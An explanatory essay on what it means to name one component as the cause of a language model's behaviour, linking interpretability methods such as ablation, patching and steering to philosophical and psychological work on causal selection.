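# Naming one component as the cause of an AI model's behaviour

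## What does it mean to call one component the cause?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Many of its results are causal claims about a single part of the network, for example that one neuron handles state capitals, one attention head fetches a fact, or one direction makes the model refuse. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes current causal work as mainly a search for the internal parts that "are responsible for some behavior". But every output of a language model depends on many parts at once. People also single out one cause among many when they explain fires and car crashes, and philosophers have long argued over what, if anything, justifies the choice.

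### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

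$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream once the attention term has gone in.

The attention term moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. The other term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the neurons.

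A single neuron often activates for several seemingly unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers also look at directions. A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space, usually mixing many entries. A feature is a direction, or some other learned unit, that researchers take to represent one concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units at a time. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for the internal part and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An experimenter can remove only the internal part. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that researchers credit with a task.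 "Component" covers all of these, from neuron to circuit, as long as an experimenter can change the part separately. Researchers disagree about which kind of component makes the best unit.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation (its value on a given input) to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. A competent model favours "have" over "has" after the fragment "The secretaries near the cars". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set chosen neurons to their average over a dataset of such fragments and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained.

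Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. On "The capital of Germany is", the model outputs "Berlin". The researcher then reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the stored value from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to produce the answer.

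Steering turns a component up or down while the model generates text. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They then multiplied the activation of a single neuron by factors between 0 and 2 (a factor of 0 ablates it). For most of the questions, they could change the top answer this way from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

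### Causal relevance

The usual account of what such experiments establish comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X will change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the system stay fixed. More loosely, a factor is causally relevant to an outcome if changing it would change the outcome or its probability, with other factors suitably fixed.

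The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* defines "intervention" strictly. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention must determine X's value by itself, overriding X's usual causes. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The intervention must also leave Y's other causes unchanged. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug violates the second condition if they recover because they expect to. Ablation raises a related worry, because setting neurons to zero can put a network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. The behaviour may then change because of the disturbance, which reveals little about what the neurons normally contribute. Arora and colleagues use averages instead of zeros in their main tests partly for this reason.

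An effect also has a size, which depends on the background. For a change in X from $x'$ to $x$ in background circumstances $B$, the encyclopedia entry defines the effect as

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

that is, the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to $x$, minus the value it takes when an intervention sets X to $x'$. Interpretability researchers commonly use a measure of the same form, which Mueller and colleagues call the indirect effect. They take a score for the output, such as the probability of "Austin", on a normal run, and subtract the score on a run in which they have set the component to some other value. The background here is the prompt together with every other component in the model. A large effect for one neuron is therefore a fact about that neuron with all the others at work around it.

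Whether a component counts as a cause can depend on whether other factors are held fixed. *Causation and Manipulability* describes two gene complexes, the second of which switches on only when the first is inactive and then produces the same trait. Disabling the first therefore doesn't change the trait. But if a geneticist keeps the second inactive, varying the first does change the trait, so the first is a cause. A single ablation with no visible effect is thus weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

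### Relevance and selection

Many factors can be causally relevant to the same effect. Suppose a lit match falls on dry leaves and a fire starts. There would have been no fire if either the match or the leaves had been missing, yet most people would call the match the cause and the leaves a condition. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, uses this case to separate causal relevance from causal selection, the practice of calling one or a few relevant factors "the cause" and demoting the rest. (The textbook example has oxygen in place of leaves. Woodward avoids it because the psychologists Cheng and Novick found that people do not regard a factor that is always present as a cause at all.) Calling the match the cause does not make the fire depend any less on the leaves. John Stuart Mill and David Lewis, who called such selection "invidious discrimination", both doubted that anything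 principled guides the choice.

A factor that people pass over when they name a cause is also different from one that played no part. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have, Billy's throw did not cause the shattering. Woodward cites experiments with simulated collisions of this sort, in which people gave the factor that would have acted second a causal rating of zero. When a match sets leaves on fire, people typically rate the leaves lower than the match but above zero.

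The neuron that Arora and colleagues steered is like the match. For the Dallas question, their tracing method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. By hand, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then tested the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. It has a striking effect, but they singled it out by its score and readable label, and the other 256 neurons were also contributing.

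### Four claims in one phrase

Papers seldom distinguish between showing that a component is relevant and selecting it as the cause. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) credits earlier researchers with finding 28 neurons in one layer "that implement a base-10 addition mechanism". *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) is subtitled "Identifying the Responsible Heads and Neurons". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how they graded ordinary verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

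"Component X is responsible for behaviour B" can express at least four claims:

- X makes some difference to B.
- X is necessary for B, or sufficient for it, on the prompts that the researchers tested.
- Of all the components that matter to B, X is the one most worth naming.
- X is the whole mechanism behind B, or the only one.

Even showing that X makes some difference requires an intervention. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to read a property off a model's activations, but the model's output may not depend on that property. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a model that did worse than chance on a forced-choice task at one stage of training. The researchers found a direction that distinguished names the text had already mentioned from new ones. If this direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290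 when they removed the direction, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. Random control directions left accuracy roughly unchanged. The direction therefore did make a difference, but it raised accuracy rather than lowering it.

Control directions matter because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network may disturb it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore counts a direction as causally relevant only if its effect significantly exceeds the effects of 100 random directions of matched size and of 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens.

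Calling a component necessary or sufficient for a behaviour claims more than that it makes a difference. It is necessary if the behaviour stops when the component is removed, and sufficient if turning the component on produces the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested one direction for both, using a kind of response it calls a derail. Steering along the direction was sufficient to produce derails. To test necessity, the researchers removed the direction at all 80 layers, since later layers can write it back in if it is removed at only one. Derails fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9, and from 23 to 5 when they repeated the test with a direction fitted on the other half of the items. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The researchers conclude that the direction carries "most of the behavior rather than all of it". This is a good result, but it shows necessity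 only to a degree, while the word "necessary" suggests a yes or no.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues stress that patching a set of components may be enough to change the output even though another pathway could have done the same. They also treat necessity as a claim about a particular input, that the output on that prompt would have been different without the component. An average over many prompts does not establish this. An experimenter can rerun that prompt with the component removed, but must still specify what stays fixed in the rest of the network.

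To show that X is the component most worth naming, more ablations of X will not help. The claim compares X with the rest, so it takes measurements of the rest, plus a standard of comparison. The standard might be the size of the effect, or how easily an engineer can adjust the component without side effects, and these need not favour the same one. A ranking also has a top entry whether or not that entry stands out. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, the researchers managed to locate a responsible attention head in every model they studied, and then searched for the best single neuron. The heads in two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, both earned perfect detection scores, yet the search for a neuron succeeded in one and failed in the other. Where it failed, the winning neuron did no better than one chosen at random. (These scores measure how well a classifier works from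 the component alone, which is not the same as how strongly the component drives the output.)

Calling X the whole mechanism is a claim about everything outside X. Circuit researchers test it with two ratios, on a scale where 0 is the score with all candidate components ablated and 1 is the score of the intact model. Faithfulness is the score that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the score that remains when they ablate the circuit itself, and should be close to 0. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues came close to both ideals with about 200 neurons, which is a small share of the model but many more than one. They compared only MLP neurons and left the attention heads intact, so the circuit can be called whole only relative to the MLP neurons.

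Calling a circuit "the only mechanism" is a still stronger claim, because other circuits can pass both tests too. Joshi and colleagues note that to claim uniqueness, researchers must rule out alternative pathways within some defined class of mechanisms. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that finding a direction that steers refusal does not imply that the direction "uniquely or exhaustively captures how refusal is represented".

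Most of the dispute over single components concerns these claims of priority and exclusivity. A well-controlled ablation can show whether a neuron makes a difference, and a count of outputs can show how often a behaviour survives without it. The assumptions behind claims of priority and exclusivity are harder to test and often go unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists some that patching studies rely on, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section in any of them that set out such assumptions. Five used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing argument. Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand, so the numbers do not show how common the practice is. A second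 audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention one.

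## Is picking one cause out of many arbitrary?

### Mill and Lewis

John Stuart Mill sets out the sceptical view in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). If a person eats a certain dish and dies as a result, people would say that eating the dish caused the death. But the same meal might not have harmed someone with a different constitution or in better health, so it killed only in combination with other conditions. Mill concludes that the "real Cause" is the whole set of conditions, and that strictly speaking nobody has a right to call any one of them alone the cause.

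He also explains why it sounds right to call the meal the cause. Eating the dish was an event, while the person's constitution and health were lasting states that might have gone on for years without harm. The meal was the last condition to be met, and its effect began at once, so it looks more closely tied to the death than the other conditions were. Mill denies that it was more closely tied, because all the conditions were equally indispensable.

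People also don't always name the last event as the cause. Mill points out that we can acceptably say a stone sinks in water because of the earth, because it is close enough for the earth's attraction to dominate, or because it is denser than water. People even name absences, such as when they say an army was surprised because its sentinel was off his post. Mill infers that the distinction between causes and conditions has no "scientific ground" from the "capricious manner" in which people choose.

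Mill's examples show only that the choice of cause varies. He says himself that it varies with "the purpose of our immediate discourse", and a choice that follows a purpose isn't capricious. When a chairman's casting vote passes a law, people sometimes call him the cause of all the law's effects, though his vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour. Mill says they do this to insist on his individual responsibility. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, people don't mention his weight as a cause because it goes without saying.

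David Lewis set the question aside. In 1973 he proposed that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links the two. In a passage quoted in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Bebb and Beebee, 2024), he lists several kinds of cause that people single out, including abnormal ones and ones under human control. He declines to discuss these "principles of invidious discrimination" because he is asking the prior question of what makes something one of the causes.

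Declining to discuss a practice doesn't show that it is arbitrary. Still, most philosophers took Mill's side, according to the 2016 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), but control and abnormality, two items on Lewis's list, already had serious defenders when he wrote.

### The cause as something we can control

The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood defended control as the basis for picking out a cause. His paper *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, from the late 1930s, distinguishes three senses of "cause". In the first, a cause gives someone a motive for acting. In the third, which scientists use, causation is a matter of natural events following laws. The second, practical sense bears directly on selection. In this sense, a cause is something that people can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent the effect. William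 Dray, in *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* (1957), describes such a cause as a handle. Collingwood's examples include the mosquito bite that causes malaria and the overloading that causes a boat to sink. He grants that such a cause always depends on other necessary conditions.

Collingwood's best-known example, from *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), is a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver says the cause was taking the corner too fast. A road engineer blames the surface or slope of the road, and a car maker blames a design with too high a centre of gravity. Each names the condition that they could change to prevent another crash. Their answers are compatible because all three conditions were relevant and each speaker has a different job.

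However, people often name causes that nobody can control. The standard example is lightning, which Woodward notes is rare but hard to intervene on. People still pick it over the dry leaves as the cause of a forest fire. People also pass over conditions that they could easily change. If a hurricane hits a region that has never had one, they blame the hurricane for the damage, although the residents could have reinforced their houses and could not have stopped the storm. So control can't fully explain how people ordinarily use the word "cause". Collingwood could accept this, since he thought the practical sense was only one of three. He recommended dropping the word "cause" in that sense and talking about means and ends instead.

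Dray defends the stronger claim that control can be enough to establish a causal connection even when nobody understands how it works. He imagines Florence Nightingale and her early helpers, who know nothing of germs. When they clean a dirty hospital, the rate of disease falls, and when they let the cleaning slip, it rises again. That is adequate evidence that dirt causes disease, but Dray adds that a causal law found this way need not explain anything. Researchers who steer a language model are often in the same position. When Arora and colleagues turned one neuron down and the answer changed from Austin to Texas, they had found a way to change the answer, and they could have found it without knowing what the neuron computes.

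Control alone also does little to single out one component, because an experimenter can change any neuron in a language model but could not change every condition behind a car crash. *Causation and Manipulability* groups Collingwood's and Woodward's theories together because both connect causes with the possibility of control. But Woodward does not require that a human be able to carry out the intervention, so his account of causal relevance leaves open which cause to select.

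### The cause as a departure from the normal course

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré start from how much people agree about causes. They observe that lawyers, historians and ordinary people, when asked what caused a fire, will all name a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or lightning rather than oxygen. This agreement would be hard to explain if the choice were haphazard.

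Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, sets out the two principles that Hart and Honoré found behind people's choice of one cause among many. First, people select abnormal conditions. A hurricane counts as the cause of damage where hurricanes are unheard of, but if they are common and the residents have done nothing to protect their houses, the residents' neglect counts as the cause. Second, people select voluntary human acts. If someone knows that a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of a neighbour's roof, that act counts as the cause of the roof's collapse.

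The second principle also determines how far back to trace the cause. Just before the collapse, the weakened roof and the wind were together enough to bring the roof down, so an investigator could stop there. Most people would trace the collapse back to the person who weakened the roof, and no further. Lipton reports in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré held the distinction between causes and mere conditions to be often a matter of fact and not of legal policy. According to Summers in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, experiments have since supported both principles as descriptions of how people judge.

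Dray objects that nothing is abnormal except by comparison with some standard, and that choosing the standard often takes a value judgment. He borrows one of Hart and Honoré's own cases, in which a famine follows a drought in a poor country. A local peasant blames the drought, because the crops are adequate in a year of ordinary rain. Officials of a world food authority blame the government for failing to build up food reserves. They agree that there would have been no famine without the drought, but they think droughts are frequent enough there that the government should prepare for them. They judge it by what governments with similar powers do. The peasant expects little from the government and sees nothing unusual in its failure.

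The same kind of disagreement can divide experts who agree on most of the facts. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's aims before 1939 were normal for a power of Germany's size, and that the real cause of the Second World War was the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to let it regain its natural place. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler's policies were far more aggressive than those of his predecessors. Dray argues that they disagreed partly because Taylor judged Hitler against several centuries of great-power politics, while Trevor-Roper judged him against the higher expectations of the years after Versailles.

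Judging whether an act was voluntary raises the same difficulty. Whether a threat left someone with no real choice depends partly on how much the threatened interests matter, so acting at gunpoint is easier to excuse than acting to avoid a frown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that "abnormal" is so vague that Hart and Honoré's view may differ only in wording from the view that selection has no basis. That seems too harsh. Once the peasant specifies a comparison with an ordinary year, whether the rains failed and whether the harvest would otherwise have been enough are questions of fact. But Hart and Honoré lack a neutral way to choose between the comparisons.

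### Fields and contrasts

J. L. Mackie made the comparison part of the causal claim. In 1965 he described how investigators might conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Nor was it necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down too. In a simplified version with only these two ways for the fire to start,

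$$\text{Fire} \iff (S \land M \land \lnot W) \lor (O \land M \land \lnot W)$$

where $S$ is the short circuit, $O$ the overturned stove, $M$ the flammable material and $W$ a working sprinkler. Each bracket is sufficient for a fire, and neither is necessary. Within the first bracket, $S$ is not redundant, because $M$ and $\lnot W$ alone would not have produced a fire. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *i*nsufficient but *n*on-redundant part of an *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient condition.

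The definition explains how something can be a cause even when another factor might have had the same effect. But it doesn't single out one cause, because the flammable material is also an INUS condition. To do that, Mackie relied on what he called the causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Suppose a man who has been exposed to radiation develops skin cancer, and someone asks why. If the question is why he has cancer now when he didn't before, the field is his own life, and the radiation may be the answer. If the question is why he developed cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, exposure is part of the field and cannot be the answer, however much it contributed.

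Speakers rarely state the field, so a critic can say that Mackie has only moved the arbitrary choice from the cause to the field. The critic is partly right, but Mackie's account is still an improvement, because two doctors who name different causes of the cancer can state their fields and find out whether they disagree about the man or were answering different questions.

Ablation experiments have fields too. If a neuron is equally active on every sentence fragment in Arora and colleagues' dataset, replacing its value with the average changes nothing, even if the model could not produce a sensible word without it. Setting the same neuron to zero may have a large effect. Using the average tests what makes the model respond differently to different fragments, while using zero tests what the model needs in order to respond at all. The choice of dataset therefore rules out some neurons as "the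 cause", just as asking only about men exposed to radiation rules out the radiation.

Contrastive accounts treat the comparison as part of the causal relation itself. In the fullest version, due to Jonathan Schaffer, a causal claim has four places: $c$ rather than $c^*$ caused $e$ rather than $e^*$. Bebb and Beebee illustrate this with a poison that kills at any dose of 20 mg or more. An assassin gives the victim 25 mg. In court, the relevant alternative is no poison, and giving 25 mg rather than none did cause the victim to die rather than survive. The assassin, who wanted to avoid wasting expensive poison, may think that the dose made no difference. This is also true, because giving 25 mg rather than 20 mg did not cause the victim to die rather than survive. The two claims sound contradictory only because "the dose caused the death" leaves out the alternatives.

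The same goes for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. If we ask why the model answers "Austin" rather than "Texas", the neuron in the "say a capital" group is a good answer, since turning it down produces "Texas". If we ask why it answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the neurons in the "Texas" group look like better candidates, because both cities are state capitals and a neuron that merely promotes capitals would not account for the difference. The prompt, output and network are the same in both cases, and only the contrast changes.

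Contrasts help explain why a speaker's choice of cause seems erratic to listeners who don't know which alternatives the speaker has in mind, but is usually predictable to those who do.

Contrasts don't settle every case, though. Jon goes on holiday, and his neighbour Jack promises to water his houseplant but forgets and watches television instead. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon or his plant, also spends the day watching television. The plant dies. It would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. Most people would call Jack's failure a cause and the Queen's not. Yet the contrasts are the same: in each case someone failed to water the plant rather than watering it, and the plant died rather than survived. Bebb and Beebee point out that a contrastive account needs something more to separate the two.

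### Relative to a purpose, but right or wrong

Much of this dispute depends on the distinction between purpose-relative and arbitrary choices. A choice of cause is purpose-relative if the right answer changes with the purpose, and arbitrary if nothing makes one answer better than another even when the purpose is fixed. A purpose-relative choice can still be wrong, just as a person can be wrong about which hospital is nearest even though the answer depends on where they are standing. Mill shows that the selection of a cause is often purpose-relative, but then describes it as if it were arbitrary.

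Suppose Collingwood's road engineer blames the surface of the road, but after resurfacing, cars skid on the bend as often as before. The engineer was wrong by the standard of their own purpose, which was to prevent crashes by changing the road. The car maker's different purpose doesn't excuse the mistake. Woodward makes the general point that once someone has specified a goal or a causal question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

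Fixing the purpose doesn't always leave a single answer. In the example of the chairman's casting vote, the law would have failed if any one of the members who voted in favour had voted against, so each of their votes mattered as much as the chairman's. If someone wants to know whose vote made the difference, naming one person would be fully arbitrary. It stops being arbitrary only if the question changes, for example to who broke the tie.

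A difference in purpose justifies naming a different cause only when it changes the standard for selecting one. Hart and Honoré distinguished inquiries that aim to explain an event from inquiries that aim to assign responsibility for it. Dray tests this distinction with the example of a plane crash. Investigators first trace the crash to a mechanic who failed to repair a fault. A later inquiry into responsibility finds that the pilot could have corrected the fault in flight but did not, and names the pilot's error as the cause. Dray argues that the two findings can't both be correct under Hart and Honoré's theory, because both inquiries select causes by the same tests of abnormality and voluntariness. If the second finding is sound, the first needs revising.

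People can criticise the choice of purpose too, as in the famine example. Whether to ask about the weather or the government depends partly on what people are entitled to expect, which measuring rainfall can't settle. Philosophers of science, including Kenneth Waters and Lauren Ross, have looked for standards for selecting causes that depend less on such expectations.

### The gardener and the Queen

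Even if selecting one cause is not arbitrary, it may threaten the idea that causation is independent of us. Bebb and Beebee explain this worry using two theses. The first, which they call egalitarianism, is that under the ordinary concept of causation, everything an effect depends on is equally a cause. The second is that causation is a natural relation, one that holds regardless of anyone's interests, inquiries or conversations.

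Jack promised to water a plant and didn't. The Queen didn't water it either, and the plant's death depended on her failure in exactly the same way as on his. If people who call only Jack's failure a cause are using the word competently and saying something true, then the ordinary concept of a cause covers only some of the things an effect depends on, and egalitarianism is false. If philosophers of causation are also studying whatever the ordinary concept refers to, then causation itself depends on who promised what. Had the Queen made the promise instead, she would have caused the plant's death, even if she and Jack had spent the day just as they did.

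What people count as statistically normal raises the same problem. Bebb and Beebee discuss an old thought experiment in which Venusian scientists watch a forest fire on Earth. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare, so the Venusians would presumably blame the oxygen, while human forest rangers blame the lightning. If both groups are right, the cause of the fire seems to depend on who is asking.

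An egalitarian can explain in two ways why people don't call the Queen's failure a cause. They may mistakenly deny that it was one, perhaps because their wish to blame someone distorts their judgment. Or they may not really deny it, but avoid saying it because it would be beside the point or would wrongly suggest that she was at fault. Bebb and Beebee think existing experiments cannot decide whether either explanation works. Many of these experiments ask people to choose a single cause, and someone who thinks there were several may still pick the most noticeable one.

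A third option is to keep the non-selective concept and admit that it isn't the ordinary one. The concept is useful, for example, when a court needs to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before deciding whether the defendant is liable. But Hart and Honoré thought that the contrast between causes and conditions was inseparable from all causal thinking. If they were right, Lewis has a problem with his evidence, because philosophers test theories of causation against intuitions about cases, and those intuitions would already include the selection he wanted to leave out.

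Woodward rejects the assumption that there is a single concept of causation. People ask several different questions about the same causal structure. They may ask what total effect one factor has on another, what effect it has along a particular route, whether one event caused another on a certain occasion, or which of several relevant factors to single out. Norms and frequencies can affect the answer to the last question without affecting the others. For example, a poison that kills 90 per cent of the people who swallow it is equally deadly however often people swallow it. The facts determine the answer to whichever question people's interests lead them to ask.

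On this view, Jack and the Queen are alike in that the plant would have survived if either had watered it. But it would make most sense to change Jack's behaviour so that plants survive in future, because he had promised to water the plant and the Queen had not. The two claims are compatible because the promise affects only the second.

This doesn't explain what the ordinary word "cause" means, which is what Bebb and Beebee wanted to know, but claims about neural networks don't depend on that meaning. Once a researcher has fixed the set-up, the size of a component's indirect effect doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But a reader can check the claim that the component is "responsible" for the behaviour only if the researcher also states the alternatives and the purpose of the choice.

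## Which cause do people pick, and why?

Mill called the choice of cause capricious, based on a few examples. Hart and Honoré answered with examples in which people reliably favour the abnormal condition. Psychologists and philosophers have since surveyed thousands of people, usually by describing an outcome that depended on two factors and asking participants how strongly they agree that one of the factors caused it.

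### Breaking a rule

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave people a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left. Each person rated a statement that one of the two had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

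The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one, and both groups usually took pens, so neither dependence nor frequency explains the gap. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain it by the rule. They argue that when something abnormal happens, people imagine how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. People readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but few imagine the assistant giving up a pen she was entitled to take.

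People may have meant only that the professor was to blame. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 professional philosophers, two stories in which someone or something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame for the outcome. In one, a patient recovers after getting a drug that a pharmacist and a doctor both approved. The pharmacist's approval is routine, while the doctor's goes against hospital policy. Agreement that the decision caused the recovery averaged 3.9 for the doctor and 2.5 for the pharmacist. In the other story, a machine short-circuits because a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, when only the black one is supposed to. Agreement averaged 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories, so the effect probably doesn't come from untrained people confusing cause with blame.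 But the doctor's 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, so although breaking the policy raised the rating, people on average didn't agree that the doctor caused the recovery.

### When either cause would do

In all these stories the outcome needs both factors. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted that the preference would reverse if either factor alone were enough. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Suzy always has permission to be there. Some participants read that Billy had permission too, and others read that he didn't. In some versions the detector responds only to two people at once, and in others one person is enough. Everyone then rated the statement that Billy caused the detector to go off.

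The first experiment used four stories of this kind, about rules. The second used four new ones in which the varied factor was either likely or unlikely. Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people for each and excluded those who misremembered the story, which left 426 and 370. The average ratings were:

| Type of norm | What the outcome needs | Factor breaks the norm | Factor fits the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
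| Rule | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People rate an abnormal factor as more of a cause when the outcome needs both factors, and as less of a cause when either would be enough. The second effect is smaller, at a little under one point in each experiment, but it is more informative, because if people were looking for someone to blame, trespassing should have raised Billy's rating however the detector worked. Icard and colleagues don't rule out blame altogether. In the one story with a good outcome, where two people get a car started, breaking a rule raised the rating less, possibly because participants were reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit.

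In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) showed participants animations in which two balls rolled towards a third and could knock it through a gate. Each moving ball had a blocker in its path, and one ball was stopped often, the other seldom. Participants then chose whether what had happened was better described by saying that the third ball went through the gate because ball A got past its blocker or because ball B did. When the third ball needed a hit from both and both got past, participants overwhelmingly chose the ball that usually got stopped. When one hit was enough, they chose the ball that usually got past. Nobody in these animations has duties or deserves blame, so moral judgment alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

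### A score for causes

Icard and colleagues suggest that people make these judgments by imagining alternatives, and imagine normal ones more often. If the cause is missing from the imagined situation, they check whether the outcome would have failed. If the cause is present, they check whether it would bring the outcome about even if other conditions had been a little different. Averaged over many imagined situations, this gives the score

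$$\kappa(C,E) = P(C\ \text{absent}) \times N + P(C\ \text{present}) \times S$$

Here $N$ is necessity, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without $C$, given what else actually happened. $S$ is sufficiency, the probability that $C$ would produce the effect when the other factors vary as they usually do.

Suppose first that a fire needs both a spark, which is present 10 per cent of the time, and dry leaves, which are present 90 per cent of the time. Each is then necessary, so $N = 1$ for both, and each is sufficient only when the other is present.

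$$\kappa(\text{spark}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$$

$$\kappa(\text{leaves}) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

If either the spark or the leaves could start the fire alone, and both are present, then neither is necessary, because the other would have started it anyway, so $N = 0$. Each is sufficient, so $S = 1$, and the scores equal the frequencies, 0.1 for the spark and 0.9 for the leaves. The leaves now rank above the spark, although both are as common as before.

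The score also accounts for the finding that people's rating of one factor can depend on how likely the other factor was. Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a given number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People call the coin flip less of a cause of his win when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The score for the coin drops from 0.99 to 0.51, because heads is much less likely to be enough when the dice have to total 12. If either heads or a high enough roll wins the game, the coin scores 0.5 whatever total the dice need, and people's ratings don't change either. When the outcome needs both factors, the score for $C$ is $1 - P(C)(1 - P(A))$, where $A$ is the other factor, so the normality of $C$ should matter more when $A$ is abnormal. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports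 robust evidence of this from a study with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning.

When the norm is a rule, the formula predicts which way a rating will move but not how far. Professor Smith routinely took pens, so $P$ can't be how often he did so. It has to stand for some blend of what is usual and what is proper, and Icard and colleagues don't say how people blend them. They also didn't test whether people really imagine alternatives one after another.

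Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a rival theory. They argue that people imagine alternatives that are both likely in general and close to what happened, and call a factor a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In one of their experiments, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. Each urn holds 20 balls, with one coloured ball in the first urn, ten in the second and 19 in the third. The player draws three coloured balls, and participants give the highest causal rating to the draw from the second urn.

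That makes sense if people are tracking correlation. The first urn almost always yields a black ball and the third almost always a coloured one, so the result usually depends on the second. At the true frequencies, drawing a coloured ball from the second urn has a correlation of about 0.91 with winning, compared with 0.22 for each of the others. Applied directly, the formula from Icard and colleagues gives 0.50 to the third urn and 0.48 to the second, so it narrowly favours the wrong urn. But they designed it for two factors, and Woodward thinks a small extension is enough to fix this. People could first pick the most likely winning pair, the second and third urns, and then the rarer draw within that pair.

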